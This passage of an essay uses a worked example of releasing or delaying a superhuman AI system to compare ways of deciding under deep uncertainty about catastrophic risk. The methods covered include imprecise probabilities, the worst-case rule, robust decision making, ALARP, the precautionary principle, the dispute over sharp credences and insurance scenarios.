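| Mean, powers of ten equally likely | 0.87% | 0.0013 | 0.06% | 0.0084 | Delay |
| Midpoint | 5% | −0.04 | 0.25% | 0.0065 | Delay |
| Worst case | 10% | −0.09 | 0.5% | 0.004 | Delay |

Delay cuts the highest plausible risk by a factor of 20, but it cuts the geometric mean by a factor of only √20, or about 4.5. A developer who uses the geometric mean values the benefit of delay at about 0.00025, a quarter of the loss from delaying, and so doesn't delay. The other three developers do, although they disagreed about whether to release the system when delay wasn't an option.

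A point estimate leaves out the information that matters most here, which is how bad the risk might be and how much the developer could do about it. The choice of averaging method also largely determines the decision. The geometric mean is especially easy to manipulate. If one more expert puts the risk at one in a trillion, the geometric mean drops to about one in three million, even though the other experts still consider 10% plausible.

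### Keeping the whole range

Some philosophers and statisticians think a person with poor evidence shouldn't reduce the range to one number. They use imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probabilities used instead of single ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member holds one precise opinion, and the committee as a whole represents what the person believes.

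In the example, committee members who put the risk below 1% want to release the system, and the others want to hold it back. If delay is an option, they can all agree not to hold the system back for good, because releasing it after the delay is worth at least 0.004 whichever member is right. Members who put the risk below 0.6% would still rather release it immediately.

When the probabilities in the set favour different options, the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) analyses the most cautious one, the worst-case rule in the table. Under this rule, the decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

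A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why a sensible person might choose this way. An urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The worst-case rule fits both, because red has a one-third chance of winning while blue might have none, and "blue or yellow" has a two-thirds chance while "red or yellow" might have only one-third.

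Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions acts as if they were applying the worst-case rule to some set of probabilities. Most of the conditions are ordinary requirements of consistency. The distinctive one is that a person who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either. In the urn, a bet on blue or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets gives a one-third chance whatever the split between blue and yellow marbles, so it protects the person against not knowing the split.

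The theorem shows that the rule is consistent but doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's choices, so a timid person with good evidence could have the same set as a bold person with poor evidence.

### Strategies that hold up across many futures

Lempert and colleagues, whose definition of deep uncertainty this field uses, use a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and use computer models to test it against thousands of plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which it does badly, revise it, and test it again. They want a strategy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

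A common measure is regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best strategy would have achieved in the same future. Assume that the safety work in the example reduces any risk above 0.5% to 0.5% and leaves lower risks unchanged. The maximum regret is then 0.094 for releasing at once, 0.01 for holding back, and 0.001 for delaying, so delay is the robust choice. Narayanan and Kapoor and the reader who challenged them could all accept this kind of policy, because it loses little if the risk is negligible and helps a lot if it is high.

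The analysts would next look for cases where delay fails. If the safety work only lowered the highest credible estimate to 3%, releasing afterwards could be worth as little as −0.021, which is worse than never releasing. They might then change the strategy so that the developer releases the system after the delay only if that estimate has fallen below 0.9%. With that rule, the developer would lose at most 0.001 on average, from the delay itself.

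The method works best where analysts have a decent model to run, as they do for water supply or flood defences. Nobody has such a model of how people might lose control of a superhuman AI, so the analysts would have to invent the futures they test strategies against. A strategy could then look robust just because they left out the futures in which it fails.

### Reasonable practicability and precaution

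British safety law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts settled what that means in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble of preventing it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This approach helps under deep uncertainty because the employer needs to estimate only how much a particular measure would help, and any doubt favours taking it. On the geometric mean, the delay in the example costs four times what it is worth, but a regulator who counted only a factor of ten as grossly disproportionate would still require it. On any of the other estimates in the table, the delay is worth more than it costs, so the developer could not justify refusing it.

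However, a developer could reduce a risk as far as was practicable and still leave it at 10%. That is why British nuclear regulators combine the duty with their upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the release counts as one year's risk, the top of the range after the delay is still 50 times the limit, but the geometric mean is just under the limit. Regulators can therefore apply the duty to reduce risk without a single probability, but they need one to apply the limit that makes the duty safe. Developers in a race could also argue that no delay is practicable while their rivals continue.

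International agreements contain several versions of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a mild one, under which governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version would support the delay in the example, but it doesn't settle whether to release the system afterwards. The experts on Mars samples did not adopt the strictest version, which requires proof that there is no appreciable risk. Under that version, a developer whose risk estimates range from 1 in a million to 0.5% would have to withhold the system permanently.

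The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, since doing nothing also carries risks. If advanced AI might prevent a pandemic, nobody can show that holding it back is safe either. The principle's defenders can reply that the two risks differ in kind, because people could still build the system after a pandemic but couldn't undo an extinction. That reply depends on the pandemic being survivable and on estimates of how likely each disaster is, which the principle was meant to avoid.

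### Numbers that come back

The worst-case rule has a similar weakness because it considers only the top of the range. It gives the same decision for a range of 1 in a million to 10% as for 9.9% to 10%. If the committee dropped every member who put the risk above 0.9%, the decision would change from holding back to releasing, even though the range below that would be the same. The rule also requires people who couldn't agree on a probability to agree on the highest probability worth taking seriously, which is no easier.

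Combined with a numeric target, the rule also gives every committee member a veto. A system would meet a target of one in a million only if nobody credible put the risk higher. Given AI researchers' published estimates, no superhuman system could pass for the foreseeable future. Some people would welcome that result, but it would depend on who was on the committee, not on evidence about the system.

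The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. In the example, the developer would release the system if the weight on the worst case was below about 10%. But that weight plays the same role in the calculation as a probability, and nobody has any evidence for what it should be.

A committee that includes every possible opinion has the opposite problem, because it can't learn from evidence. However many tests a system passes, some members will still expect it to fail because they started out so sure that it would. For evidence to narrow the range of opinions, someone has to exclude the most stubborn members in advance, and choosing whom to exclude is again a judgment about which probabilities are reasonable.

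### The dispute over sharp credences

Some philosophers think a perfectly rational person would never hold a range of probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that holding a range leads to bad choices, even when an exact probability seems silly. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A range such as 10% to 80% for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems more honest than an exact number.

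Imagine that someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10% to 80%, and knows that a bookmaker will offer two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with a single probability always takes at least one of them, since A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. For a person with the range, each bet looks good on some of the probabilities and bad on others. Under many rules philosophers have proposed, it would be rational for this person to refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5.

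Elga rejects several ways out. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to them. Someone who thought the evidence too vague for an exact probability should find an exact price just as odd. The person could instead take their refusal of A to narrow the range to 60–80%, and so accept B. But refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather, and Elga compares this to becoming confident of rain because you have put on a poncho. The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga answers that if they care only about money, the refusal shouldn't affect their choice about B, because B offers the same prospects either way.

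Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument was too quick about the worst-case rule. A person who follows the rule and thinks ahead will see that if they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will want B too, because the pair guarantees $5 while A alone might lose money on average. So they accept both. But the rule can still lead people to pay to avoid relevant information.

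For example, suppose someone has tossed a fair coin but not yet shown it. A bet on the coin wins $30 for heads and loses $10 for tails, so it is worth $10 on average. The same person draws a marble from an urn of blue and yellow marbles in unknown proportion, and offers to reveal whether the coin and marble "match", meaning heads with blue or tails with yellow. If they match, the chance of heads equals the unknown share of blue marbles. If they don't, it equals the unknown share of yellow ones. Either answer changes the chance of heads from 50% to a number that could be almost anything, and a person following the worst-case rule would then refuse the bet. That person would therefore pay nearly $10 not to hear the answer. For the same reason, a regulator who followed the rule could prefer not to see the results of an ambiguous safety test.

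The philosopher James Joyce, one of the best-known defenders of imprecise credences, responded to this kind of example in 2010. He argued that the range should widen because the answer ties the coin to something the person knows nothing about. The set of probabilities records that connection, even though the two ends of the range don't. His main point is that vague evidence doesn't support a single number, however clever the person who holds it. This explains why someone might hold a range, but it doesn't justify giving up the $10. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds that the standard theory also has serious difficulty representing someone who has no opinion. Carr (2019) argues instead that precise credences can do everything imprecise ones do, and do it better, because a person who is unsure what the evidence supports can still hold exact credences about what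 it supports.

The dispute matters less for AI policy than it seems. Elga argues that each person's probability should be sharp, but leaves open whether two rational people with the same evidence could have different ones. If one expert says 1 in a million and another says 1 in 10, both have sharp probabilities, but a regulator who consults them still faces a range.

### Scenarios and insurers

All of these methods require a range that includes the serious dangers, and it won't include dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to fill this gap. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the third group into the second.

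They base their proposal on an exercise that US law already requires of insurers. For 2024, the government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, an agency would publish a similar scenario, such as a terrorist who uses an AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters would estimate how likely it was and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to its running total, publish it and write the next scenario.

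Suppose the underwriters expect a particular disaster once in 1,000 years, with losses of $50 billion. That adds $50 million to the expected yearly loss. If analysts who don't write scenarios have only a 20% chance of thinking of this disaster, they underestimate the expected yearly loss by $40 million on average.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an underwriter's estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened. They assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which makes the total less certain but doesn't bias it. There is no evidence for that assumption, and the earlier experiments with rewording questions about extinction give reason to doubt it. The Atlanta exercise is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because it asked insurers to estimate losses and not probabilities, which are harder to estimate. A bomb on one corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday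 is extremely unlikely, so the underwriters would also have to decide how many similar attacks each scenario represents.

The underwriters' estimates could also be too high, and a single inflated figure for a terrifying scenario might lead a regulator to ban a technology. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to reduce this problem, since underwriters can see each required step, and they want the writers and underwriters to work independently. They also warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may come to believe they have imagined nearly every danger. The total across scenarios leaves out any danger they have not imagined, so it is a poor choice for the top of the range.

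### Stopping in the fog

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, thinks the absence of a reliable probability is itself a reason to stop. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The company's case is worse because nobody knows the probability and the company hasn't asked the people it puts at risk. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system, and judges the present risk to be at least 10%.

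Häggström also explains why a risk limit for each release isn't enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for AI's potential benefits. If companies took that risk with every new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or just under 50%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Häggström compared this to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the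 reduced speed in his comparison from 50 to 85. If people lose control after six more generations of models, the waits add up to 84 days. Amodei would like the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations, but he won't adopt them alone.

The argument assumes that the driver is near a canyon, though it doesn't require an estimate of where the edge is. Someone who thinks the risk is at most one in a million would keep driving. The argument also assumes that going slower doesn't help the driver see the edge in time. This is the real disagreement with Amodei, who expects the extra time to make the technology safer.

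In the worked example, the worst-case rule favors delaying and then releasing over holding back only if the delay brings the highest credible risk below 0.9%. A delay that cuts it from 10% to 9% isn't worthwhile if the developer could hold back instead. Häggström has good reason to doubt that a 14-day delay would bring the risk below 0.9%, since Anthropic hasn't said how much risk the delay would remove.

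Stopping also has a worst case if other companies carry on. Suppose their systems would leave the risk at up to 10% even if one developer held back. Holding back would then be worth −0.1 at worst and releasing −0.09, so the worst-case rule would favour releasing by 0.01. Häggström rejects this reasoning. He holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever its rivals do. That is a moral principle about what a company may do itself, and a range of probabilities can't settle whether it is right.
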